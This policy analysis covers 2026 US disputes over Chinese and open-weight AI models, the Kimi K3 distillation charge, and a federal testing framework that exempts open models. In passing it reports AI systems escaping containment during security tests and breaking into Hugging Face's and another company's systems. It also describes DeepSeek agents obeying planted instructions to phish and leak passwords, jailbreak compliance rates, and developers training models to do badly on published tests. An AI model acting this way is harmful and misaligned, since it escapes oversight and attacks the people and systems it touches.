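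The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, signed a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would require five full-time employees, cost $35 million through 2031, and lead to penalties on "very few additional people and entities".

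### Kimi K3 and the White House

The administration had already discussed tougher measures in private. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes four that officials considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department would put several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List.
- Commerce would use its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. It got as far as circulating draft rules.
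- An executive order would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish a warning to discourage companies from using the models.

Officials who opposed regulating innovation stopped all four. Some of them, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web design code. It also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general text ranking, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot first offered K3 only as a hosted service and promised to release the weights on 27 July.

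On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build K3, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct. But Kratsios also praised ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

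Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote on 24 July that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, and that Beijing was apparently considering export limits on its own open models. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had been debating the options with Bessent and Lutnick, including forbidding American cloud companies to do business with Chinese makers of open models. The administration backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected.

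### The industry letter of 24 July

The objections came mainly in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter had the backing of more than 20 companies on the first day, according to Miller's *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (2026), and over 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

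NVIDIA and the other signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training one, and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of weights once they publish them and modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that closed models can also fail or leak in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask the government to fund computing power and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions". Their position on distillation is close to Kratsios's, in that they defend the technique and accept targeted legal action against unlawful extraction.

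The letter never mentions China, so companies could sign it without defending Moonshot. This helped it attract a broad coalition, but it also meant the signatories did not answer the House chairmen's complaints about censorship and Chinese law.

Most of the signatories would lose money from a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers they run on. Meta and Google also publish open models of their own. DoorDash signed too, and the House chairmen wrote to it a few days later about its use of Chinese models. OpenAI is a less obvious signatory because it earns most of its money from closed models, though it also publishes the gpt-oss models. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" but would not directly oppose a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models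 to stay available* (2026). The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed only later.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. David Sacks, a venture investor who advises the White House, had accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. One of Axios's unnamed sources said that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. In a reply published within days of the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Axios's source did not say which labs had made the proposals, so both accounts may be true.

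Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for war or repression. A ban on open models would not help, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. Amodei also worries that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously, and thinks open models may well be riskier than closed ones in these respects. But Amodei sees no use in stopping American businesses from running open models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

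Amodei instead proposes that the government block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and their results would determine whether an open model was too dangerous. Testing would be fully effective only if it included China, which Amodei thinks is possible at least for biological weapons.

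All three measures would also benefit Anthropic commercially. It sells only closed models, and the chip and distillation measures would slow its cheapest rivals. It already tests its models before release, so a testing requirement would cost it less than it would cost a company that does not. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and Amodei also opposes a ban on business use, even though it would remove some of Anthropic's competition.

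Two articles in Just Security take positions on either side of Amodei's. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring any model, Chinese or American, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before it enters the US market. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also starts with testing, but as a step towards restricting Chinese models.

### Thinking Machines and staged release

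Thinking Machines, an American company founded by Mira Murati, published its first open model, Inkling, in July. Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, her company's proposal, updates the staged release that OpenAI tried then. Under the proposal, a developer would first offer a strong model to a limited group through an API, so that defenders could find and fix weaknesses early. The developer could then let vetted users fine-tune the model on its own servers, open monitored access to the public, and publish the weights if the evidence supported that. At each stage it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

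The company uses Inkling as its worked example. It ran its own tests on the model, then gave early access to four outside organisations, which looked for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and cyberattacks, and deceptive behaviour. It also fine-tuned copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested those. The altered copies did no better on weapons and cyber tasks than open models already available, so the company published the weights.

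This is a marginal-risk test, so as long as the strongest open models are Chinese, an American company that follows it is partly letting Chinese developers decide what is safe to release. Thinking Machines says that comparison with existing models is not enough by itself, and that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. But it has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper that also proposes risk-based tiers of release, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to publish an advanced model.

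The company has a commercial interest in one of these stages because it sells Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers. The company says such services offer most of the benefits of openness with less risk. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) noted that the company's later models might not be open.

### August to December

The House chairmen softened their position after the letter. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (31 July 2026), they acknowledged that companies choose Chinese open models because they are capable, cheap and adaptable. They now wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards" for sensitive uses and better American open models. They were also examining whether the country had an adequate open-weight strategy to keep companies from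 having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

In August the administration left open models out of its voluntary testing framework. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that restricting Chinese models was a separate "access and procurement fight" that officials were still negotiating. Limits on government purchasing would be far easier to impose than a ban, because agencies can write them into contracts. These limits can also affect private firms, since a supplier may not want to maintain separate products for the government and other customers. In July an unnamed source had told Axios to expect this kind of pressure, calling it "slower and more durable" than a ban.

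A House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, on 1 September, five days after its introduction. The bill still needed the approval of the full Energy and Commerce Committee. According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the Commerce Department would assess whether foreign adversaries' models pose risks to Americans' data or to supply chains, censor content, or help with weapons. The department would publish its findings with a comparison of the models' cost and performance against American open models. This is close to what the chairmen had asked for in July. Evans's description includes no ban on using Chinese models.

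In October, members of both parties proposed a gentler measure, under which NIST, the government's standards institute, would write guidance to help companies resist distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). H.R. 8283 had still not passed in mid-November, when a student article urged Congress to pass it and the administration to put the Chinese companies involved on the Entity List (Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*).

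On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they benefit companies in every sector, partly by lowering AI costs (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group's members build AI into the software they sell, so cheap models save them money too.

### Four different targets

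Kimi K3 attracted so much attention partly because almost every complaint applied to it. It was open and Chinese, the White House said Moonshot had copied an American model to make it, and it could carry out some cyberattacks. But rules aimed at each of these four traits would cover very different sets of models.

| Target | What a rule would cover | What it would miss | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
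| Openness | Every downloadable model, including American ones such as Inkling | Closed models, including any that China builds for its army | None that a company or official here has publicly backed |
| Chinese origin | Chinese models, whether downloaded or hosted | Equally capable models from elsewhere | The 2025 plans for supply-chain rules and liability for hosts |
| Distillation | Foreign companies that illicitly copied American closed models, whether or not they publish the result | Chinese models trained independently | H.R. 8283 |
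| Dangerous capability | Any model that is good enough at cyberattacks or biology | Censorship, data collection and dependence on China | Anthropic's mandatory tests |

Participants in the dispute often apply arguments about one target to another. Garbarino cited the theft of American technology as a reason for companies to avoid Chinese models generally, although some Chinese developers may not have stolen anything. The industry letter defends openness, which few people in government were attacking by July. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) distinguishes three harms from distillation alone: rivals get research without paying for it, foreign armies may use the copied abilities, and a copy may lack the original's safeguards. Only the loss of safeguards has much to do with misuse by criminals, and it would be just as serious if an American had made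 the copy.

### Whether open models help defenders or attackers

The signatories and Amodei disagree most clearly about who gains from openness. Some evidence about the benefit to attackers comes from UK AISI and CAISI, which tested Kimi K3 on flaws in Chrome and had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours.

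| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest American models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

K3 succeeded in only one attempt in ten, but if that is its true success rate, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. However, the network had no active defenders and the testers did not penalise K3 for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts would be much riskier against a real company. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

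The American models did better, but again with their safeguards switched off. With them on, a criminal might get more help from K3 than from a much stronger closed model, and so might a security team whose closed model refuses to work on an attack.

In one well-known case from the defenders' side, OpenAI's models escaped their controls during a security test in July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face fought them off with the help of open-weight models and says such models can do better than commercial ones at this work. The attacking models were closed, which supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not necessarily safe. But this is a single incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

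A research centre attached to the Department of Homeland Security told House members that extremists were increasingly using models with the safeguards removed. The committee's summary of the briefing includes no numbers and no assessment of how much the models helped.

On balance, the evidence from cybersecurity favours the signatories for now. Defenders can fix flaws once they find them, and the strongest tools are still in closed models, which developers can offer to defenders first. Anthropic did this in April with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The advantage depends on defenders installing fixes in time and on open models staying behind. UK AISI has estimated that open models trail by only four to seven months.

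Biology is different because, as Amodei points out, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with common materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years at best. The signatories' argument about giving defenders the same tools does not resolve this problem. One partial remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Thinking Machines cites early studies in which developers filtered out documents on weapons and the models did worse on harmful tasks without losing unrelated abilities. It admits that a strong enough model might infer the missing knowledge.

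### Whether Chinese models carry their own risks

The best public evidence on the risks of Chinese open-weight models comes from CAISI, which compared three DeepSeek models with American ones in September 2025. In one set of simulated tests, models acting as agents, for example to handle email, encountered hidden instructions from an attacker. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow them, and some sent phishing emails or gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

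The jailbreak result is little help in judging the risk from criminals, who can strip the safeguards from an American open model as well. The result on hidden instructions matters to honest businesses, because an attacker could use such instructions to turn a company's own AI agent against it. Airbnb therefore has reason to be careful, but the weakness is in particular models from 2025, and a buyer could test for it in a model from any country.

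Censorship is more closely tied to origin because Chinese developers have to follow Chinese rules on political content. It matters far more for a chatbot that teaches history than for a tool that sorts invoices. It may also affect other work, such as coding. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this deliberately.

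A deliberate backdoor would be the strongest reason to single out Chinese models. Officials have talked about the possibility, but neither the House chairmen nor the White House has published an example. Outsiders can search open weights for a backdoor, but they cannot be sure of finding it if there is one.

### How strong the distillation charge is

Kratsios did not publish the evidence that Moonshot had copied Fable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported strong suspicions of industrial-scale distillation but no evidence that K3 had been distilled from Mythos, Anthropic's stronger model. Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been copied from OpenAI's.

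The dates make the charge against K3 harder to assess. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone from mid-June to 1 July because of Lutnick's order, and K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot would have had to collect most of the outputs before the shutdown or use them very late in training. Either is possible, especially if Moonshot could add a final round of fine-tuning in days.

Even if the charge is true, copies of K3 already in use would retain what the model learned if Moonshot were punished. H.R. 8283 could still discourage another attempt by a Chinese company that wants American customers, because the company could lose them. It would do less to deter a company that mainly wants to help the Chinese state.

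### Whether a ban on business use would reduce misuse

Amodei, Nvidia's allies and most independent commentators agree that a ban that applied only to American businesses would do little to stop criminals. Criminals can ignore the law and download the model files from abroad.

Forbidding American cloud companies from hosting the models would have somewhat more effect. K3 is far too large for a home computer, so a careless or poorly funded attacker might depend on a cheap hosted version. But foreign companies could offer the same service, and smaller Chinese models would still run on a laptop. American security teams would also lose access to models they use for defence. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* similarly warns that restricting access could create new risks.

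A business ban might protect companies from the weaknesses that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models, reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, and deprive Moonshot of some of the licence fees it charges large hosts. It would also raise costs for the companies that now use these models, since the best American open model was well behind K3.1 Pro in November. Lawmakers who care most about dependence on China could reasonably accept those costs, but the ban would do very little to reduce the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

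## The 2026 federal testing framework that exempts open models

The federal government reviews some of the strongest American models before release, under a voluntary programme that exempts open models. The programme comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials added the exemption in August, in a framework they showed to a few companies but did not publish.

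### What the order set up

The Congressional Research Service says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Much of the order is about defence. For example, the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and distribute patches.

Section 3 deals with the models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up a process. Under the text from the White House, it works like this:

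1. Officials develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
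5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The order has the NSA director decide the threshold but is less clear about who applies it to a particular model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects the NSA to administer the benchmark, so the agency probably does both. The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If the partners also had the model for 30 days, the public would get it about two months after the government did.

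Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or publishing models. David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for that language, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The source also credited Sacks with shortening the window to 30 days and keeping the programme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. Just Security argued that the president could not have created a licensing system by order anyway, unless an existing or new law authorised it.

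The disclaimer covers only what officials do under Section 3, and another section preserves the powers that agencies already have. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, saying the government had asked it to, and the administration approved a wider launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites both events as evidence that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. Both happened before the framework was complete and involved closed models, but they would still make companies hesitate to refuse a review.

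### What officials told companies in August

Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and adds that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release.

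During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment where only certain employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. The officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, which makes the results more relevant to the released product but leaves less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

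These details come from unnamed people describing a document they could not keep. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from 9 September, reported that companies had commented on a draft but could not scan or photograph the final version and were largely working from memory. Small differences between news accounts may therefore come from differences in what people remembered.

### Whether the exemption covers foreign models

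One such difference is whether the exemption covers only U.S. models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), a Politico story based on three people familiar with the policy, described an exemption for open-source and open-weight models in general. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that it covers open models "made by U.S. companies".

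No later report or released text has settled which is right. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models were covered among the things outsiders did not know.

The two accounts differ little in practice. Ramkumar also reported that the framework asks only the makers of closed American models to submit them. Kimi K3 would go unreviewed under both accounts, either because it is exempt as an open model or because the framework does not cover Chinese models. Moonshot would have been very unlikely to submit it voluntarily anyway. One source told Axios that the programme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

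The wording could matter if an American company fine-tuned Kimi K3.1 Pro for security work and published the result. Politico's version would exempt that model. Under the Journal's version, someone would have to decide whether the company had "made" a model that got most of its abilities from Moonshot.

A harder problem is that the review is supposed to happen before release, when every model is still closed, so the exemption can only depend on what the developer plans to do. A company following the staged release that Thinking Machines proposes would offer its model through an API first and publish the weights later. During the first stage, the model would fit the definition of a covered model, and it is unclear from the news accounts whether a promise to publish the weights would change that. The accounts also don't define "open", so it is unknown whether a model with a restrictive licence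 like K3's would be exempt.

### How a capability test works without a size threshold

Biden's order, the California and New York laws and the diffusion rule all started from a threshold of 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14409 sets no compute or parameter threshold. A model of any size can qualify, depending on what it can do in the NSA's tests.

Suppose the classified benchmark consists of 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60. An efficient closed model trained with 10^25 operations solves 65 of them and is covered. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, mainly to write fiction, solves 40 and is not. California's law, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, would give the opposite result in both cases. The real benchmark may look nothing like this, but the example shows why a capability test suits the open models of 2026. California's threshold would probably exclude even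 the strongest of them, while a cyber test could cover any that became good enough at hacking if the framework did not exempt open models.

The order and the framework also seem to measure capability differently. The order calls for a threshold, which suggests a fixed level of ability, while the framework's term "state-of-the-art" suggests a comparison with the best current models. If the best closed model solves 65 tasks this August and 85 next February, an open model that solves 65 in February has crossed a fixed threshold of 60 but is not state-of-the-art. This would usually be the case, since open models have been trailing in cybersecurity by roughly four to seven months. A definition based on the best current models could therefore leave out most open models even if officials dropped the exemption, although attackers could do as much with the open February model as with the closed August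 one.

The benchmark that determines a model's status covers only cyber capability. A model unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not meet the order's test unless it was also good at hacking. The framework's phrase "national security risks" might be broad enough to include such a model, but nobody outside the process can check.

### What a developer can know in advance

With a capability test, a company has to commit the money for training without knowing whether the test will cover the finished model.

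Once a company has a working model, it can run public cyber tests, compare the results with those of models that are probably covered, and ask the government for a determination. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The company still won't know which tasks the NSA uses or what score triggers coverage. It also won't know whether the testers remove the model's safeguards, which would greatly affect the result. In June, WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) expected the criteria to be a focus of agency rulemaking in the following months, but officials settled them in private.

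According to Ramkumar's sources, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The sources also expected companies and the White House to disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means, so developers just behind the three leaders have the least certainty about whether they would have to take part. Fortune (2026) reported that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

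There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to do badly on a published test and detailed hacking tasks might help attackers. In *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a Daily Signal report, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted this but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction is sensible, because the government could publish the definition of an open model, the steps of the review and the right to challenge a decision without revealing any test questions.

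Secrecy would be a bigger problem if the tests became mandatory. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents the benchmark as a basis for a mandatory system, and a stronger one than Biden's order. But a classified score would not meet the clear, reviewable standard that the First Amendment might require of a licensing system for model weights.

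### Arguments for the exemption

Review would delay open developers' releases and raise their costs. A company would have to hold back a finished model, keep it in a secure environment and record who used it, which is easier for Google than for a start-up. Fortune noted that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Their customers would also benefit if the exemption brought cheap, adaptable models to market sooner.

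The administration also wants American open models to become a top choice around the world, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). A review that delayed American open models but not Chinese ones would work against that goal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. However, the harm from a 30-day delay is easy to exaggerate because the best American open models are already months behind the best closed ones.

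The exemption affects only open models that reach the threshold, because models below it are not covered whether or not their weights are public. Dahlkamp and colleagues pointed out that open models did not yet match the leading American ones. If no open model can do what worries the NSA, reviewing them would waste time, but the threshold already excludes them. This argument against reviewing open models no longer holds for one that reaches the threshold.

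The programme's secrecy is a better argument for the exemption. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give a favoured political party early access, without the public finding out. Extending the programme to open models would put more developers under that informal power. The think tank does not use this argument to defend the exemption. It wants Congress to write the rules, with disclosure and court review for any restriction, including those on open-weight models.

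### Arguments against it

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a model's risks do not depend on the business decision to publish its weights. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark. The closed version 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test that an outside testing firm had set up incorrectly, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it began selling access to the model. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this plan is no reason to test that version less rigorously.

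The principle is right, but the example is weaker than it appears. If Ramkumar's sources were correct that Meta might not have to submit even its closed models, version 1.1 could have avoided review too. The accident was also a failure to contain a model during testing, which is a different problem from how others might misuse the published weights.

The exemption also removes the review from open models, where problems discovered after release do the most damage because nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic's proposed tests would cover both open and closed models.

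The NSA's benchmark is meant to measure what a model can do, so testing an open model would be worthwhile even though users can strip out its safeguards in minutes. Testers can remove the safeguards themselves before they start, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and officials would learn something useful about every later copy. MacCarthy responds differently to the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is useless, arguing that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. That reply understates the difference, because a closed developer can block a customer who tries.

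Another objection is that the government could not enforce a ban on a model that failed testing. MacCarthy responds that a ban would reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and would drive dangerous models underground, where most businesses would not use them. The objection applies mainly to models that are already public. Before an American developer releases its model, the difficulty is legal, because the order disclaims any power to delay the release.

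MacCarthy also argues that exempting open models gives up leverage with China. If every model had to meet American safety rules to enter the American market, China would have more reason to cooperate on the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

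### An open model as capable as a covered closed one

Suppose two American companies each finish a model on 1 September, and each model solves 65 of the 100 tasks in the imaginary benchmark. One company keeps its weights private and agrees to a full 30-day review, then gives its partners a month of access before the public launch. The other publishes its weights immediately.

| Date | Closed model | Open model |
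|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The government gets access | Anyone can download it |
| 1 October | Trusted partners start using it to find and fix flaws | Attackers have had it for 30 days |
| 1 November | The public gets it, with safeguards the developer can update | Copies keep working whatever the developer does |

The company with the open model has broken no federal rule. If it trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations, California would not require it to publish a transparency report either. The government might learn what the model can do at the same time as everyone else, by testing the public copy.

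Publishing the open model also undermines the review of the closed one. Hospitals and utilities get early access so they can fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool, but here the attackers get theirs a month before the partners do. Once the open model is out, withholding the closed one from the partners until 1 October mostly delays the defenders, so the government would do better to cut the review short. It could also warn operators of critical infrastructure and use the clearinghouse to speed up patches.

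Defenders can also download the open model on 1 September. A large bank with a good security team might start work that afternoon, but a rural hospital probably would not.

If the open company had volunteered its model for the same 30 days, the government could have found the most serious flaws that the model could exploit and started fixing them before its release. The order would allow this, because it offers the framework to "AI developers" without excluding any. But if the reviewers thought the model too dangerous to publish, they could not use the order to stop its release. The Commerce Department could send an export letter like the one Anthropic received, but the department's legal authority over publication is doubtful.

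The case is still hypothetical as far as the public knows. Kimi K3 performed well below the strongest closed models in the British and American cyber tests, and the NSA has not published its threshold or any results.

### August to December

Officials were already considering a change when they presented the framework. Mitchell reported that on 4 August they told companies they might add open models later. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying the Journal's reporting, also said open models might face review after a breakthrough in capability. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. This change would resolve the two-company case if "frontier-level" meant a fixed level of danger. If it meant keeping up with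 the best closed models, a dangerous open model could stay exempt as long as it trailed them.

The NSA appeared to want broad access to AI models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency was taking a key role in the testing, though its deputy director would not name the participating companies.

Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right asked for its release, and that most open-source developers had been left out of the preview. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation had already filed a freedom of information request, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. The text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains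 hidden* that month, and when Conner wrote in October.

By early December the White House had not announced any extension of the framework to open models. Attention had moved to the NSA's private dealings with developers during an alarm over AI and encryption. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the agency's efforts as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

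## The same models under each definition

The table applies six sets of rules to five models: the 2023 order, SB 53, the RAISE Act, the federal draft, the 2025 export rule and the 2026 framework. The answers assume that every rule is in force and that each developer does business where the rule applies. For the federal draft, the table uses the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An answer is "unknowable" when the fact that would decide it is secret.

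| Rule | Llama 3.1 405B | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3.1 32B | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, definition | Covered: 405 billion parameters | Covered: 116.8 billion in total | Covered: 2.8 trillion in total | Covered: 32 billion | Unknowable: secret size (probably covered) |
| 2023 order, duty to report | Not covered: 3.8 × 10^25 operations | Not covered: below 10^25 | Probably not covered: estimates of 1.0 to 3.1 × 10^25 | Not covered: about 1.1 × 10^24 | Unknowable: secret compute (probably covered) |
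| SB 53 | Not covered: compute | Not covered: compute | Probably not covered: compute | Not covered: compute | Unknowable: secret compute (probably covered) |
| RAISE Act | Not covered: compute | Not covered: compute | Probably not covered: compute | Not covered: compute | Unknowable: secret compute (probably covered) |
| Federal draft | Not covered: compute | Not covered: compute | Probably not covered: compute | Not covered: compute | Unknowable: secret compute (probably covered) |
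| 2025 export rule | Not covered: published weights | Not covered: published weights | Not covered: published weights | Not covered: published weights | Unknowable: closed, with secret compute (probably covered) |
| 2026 framework | Not covered: open weights | Not covered: open weights | Not covered: open weights | Not covered: open weights | Unknowable: secret criteria (probably covered) |

The first row goes by size, as NTIA did. If officials had applied the order's capability condition strictly, gpt-oss-120b would probably not have met the definition, judging by OpenAI's own misuse test, and neither would Olmo.

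### Why the open models fall outside

The four open models meet only the 2023 definition, which required no report for models below the compute threshold. Under that definition, Olmo, a research model from a non-profit, was a potential security risk, although the non-profit trained it with about one-ninetieth of the threshold compute.

The exemptions for open models probably make little difference to these four models. All four appear to be below 10^26 operations, so the export rule would not have covered them even without its exemption. If officials dropped the exemption from the 2026 framework, only Kimi K3 would have a realistic chance of being covered. Its results in the British and American cyber tests make that doubtful too.

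K3 is also probably further below the compute threshold than Llama, which is two years older. Meta used 38% of the threshold, while Moonshot used somewhere between 10% and 31% before reinforcement learning. Yet Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Moonshot described K3 as competitive with Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model.

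Fable 5.2 is the most likely of the five models to be covered, but outsiders can't prove that it is, although they can show that Olmo is exempt. Anthropic knows how much compute it used, and a regulator could ask for that figure. The Commerce Department used none of these definitions when it restricted an earlier version, Fable 5, in June.

Industry and government mostly agree that the law should single out the most advanced systems, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes. They have tried five main ways to define these systems, which differ in who can check whether a model qualifies and how early.

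| Measure | Who can measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The developer, and anyone once the weights are public | Before training |
| Training compute | The developer, and a cloud provider that supplied the chips | An estimate before training, a total afterwards |
| Money spent or earned | The developer and its auditors | After the company has spent or earned it |
| Tested capability | Anyone with access to both the model and the tests | Once there is a working model |
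| Position relative to the best open model | Anyone who can test or estimate both models | Once the open model is out, and again after each new release |

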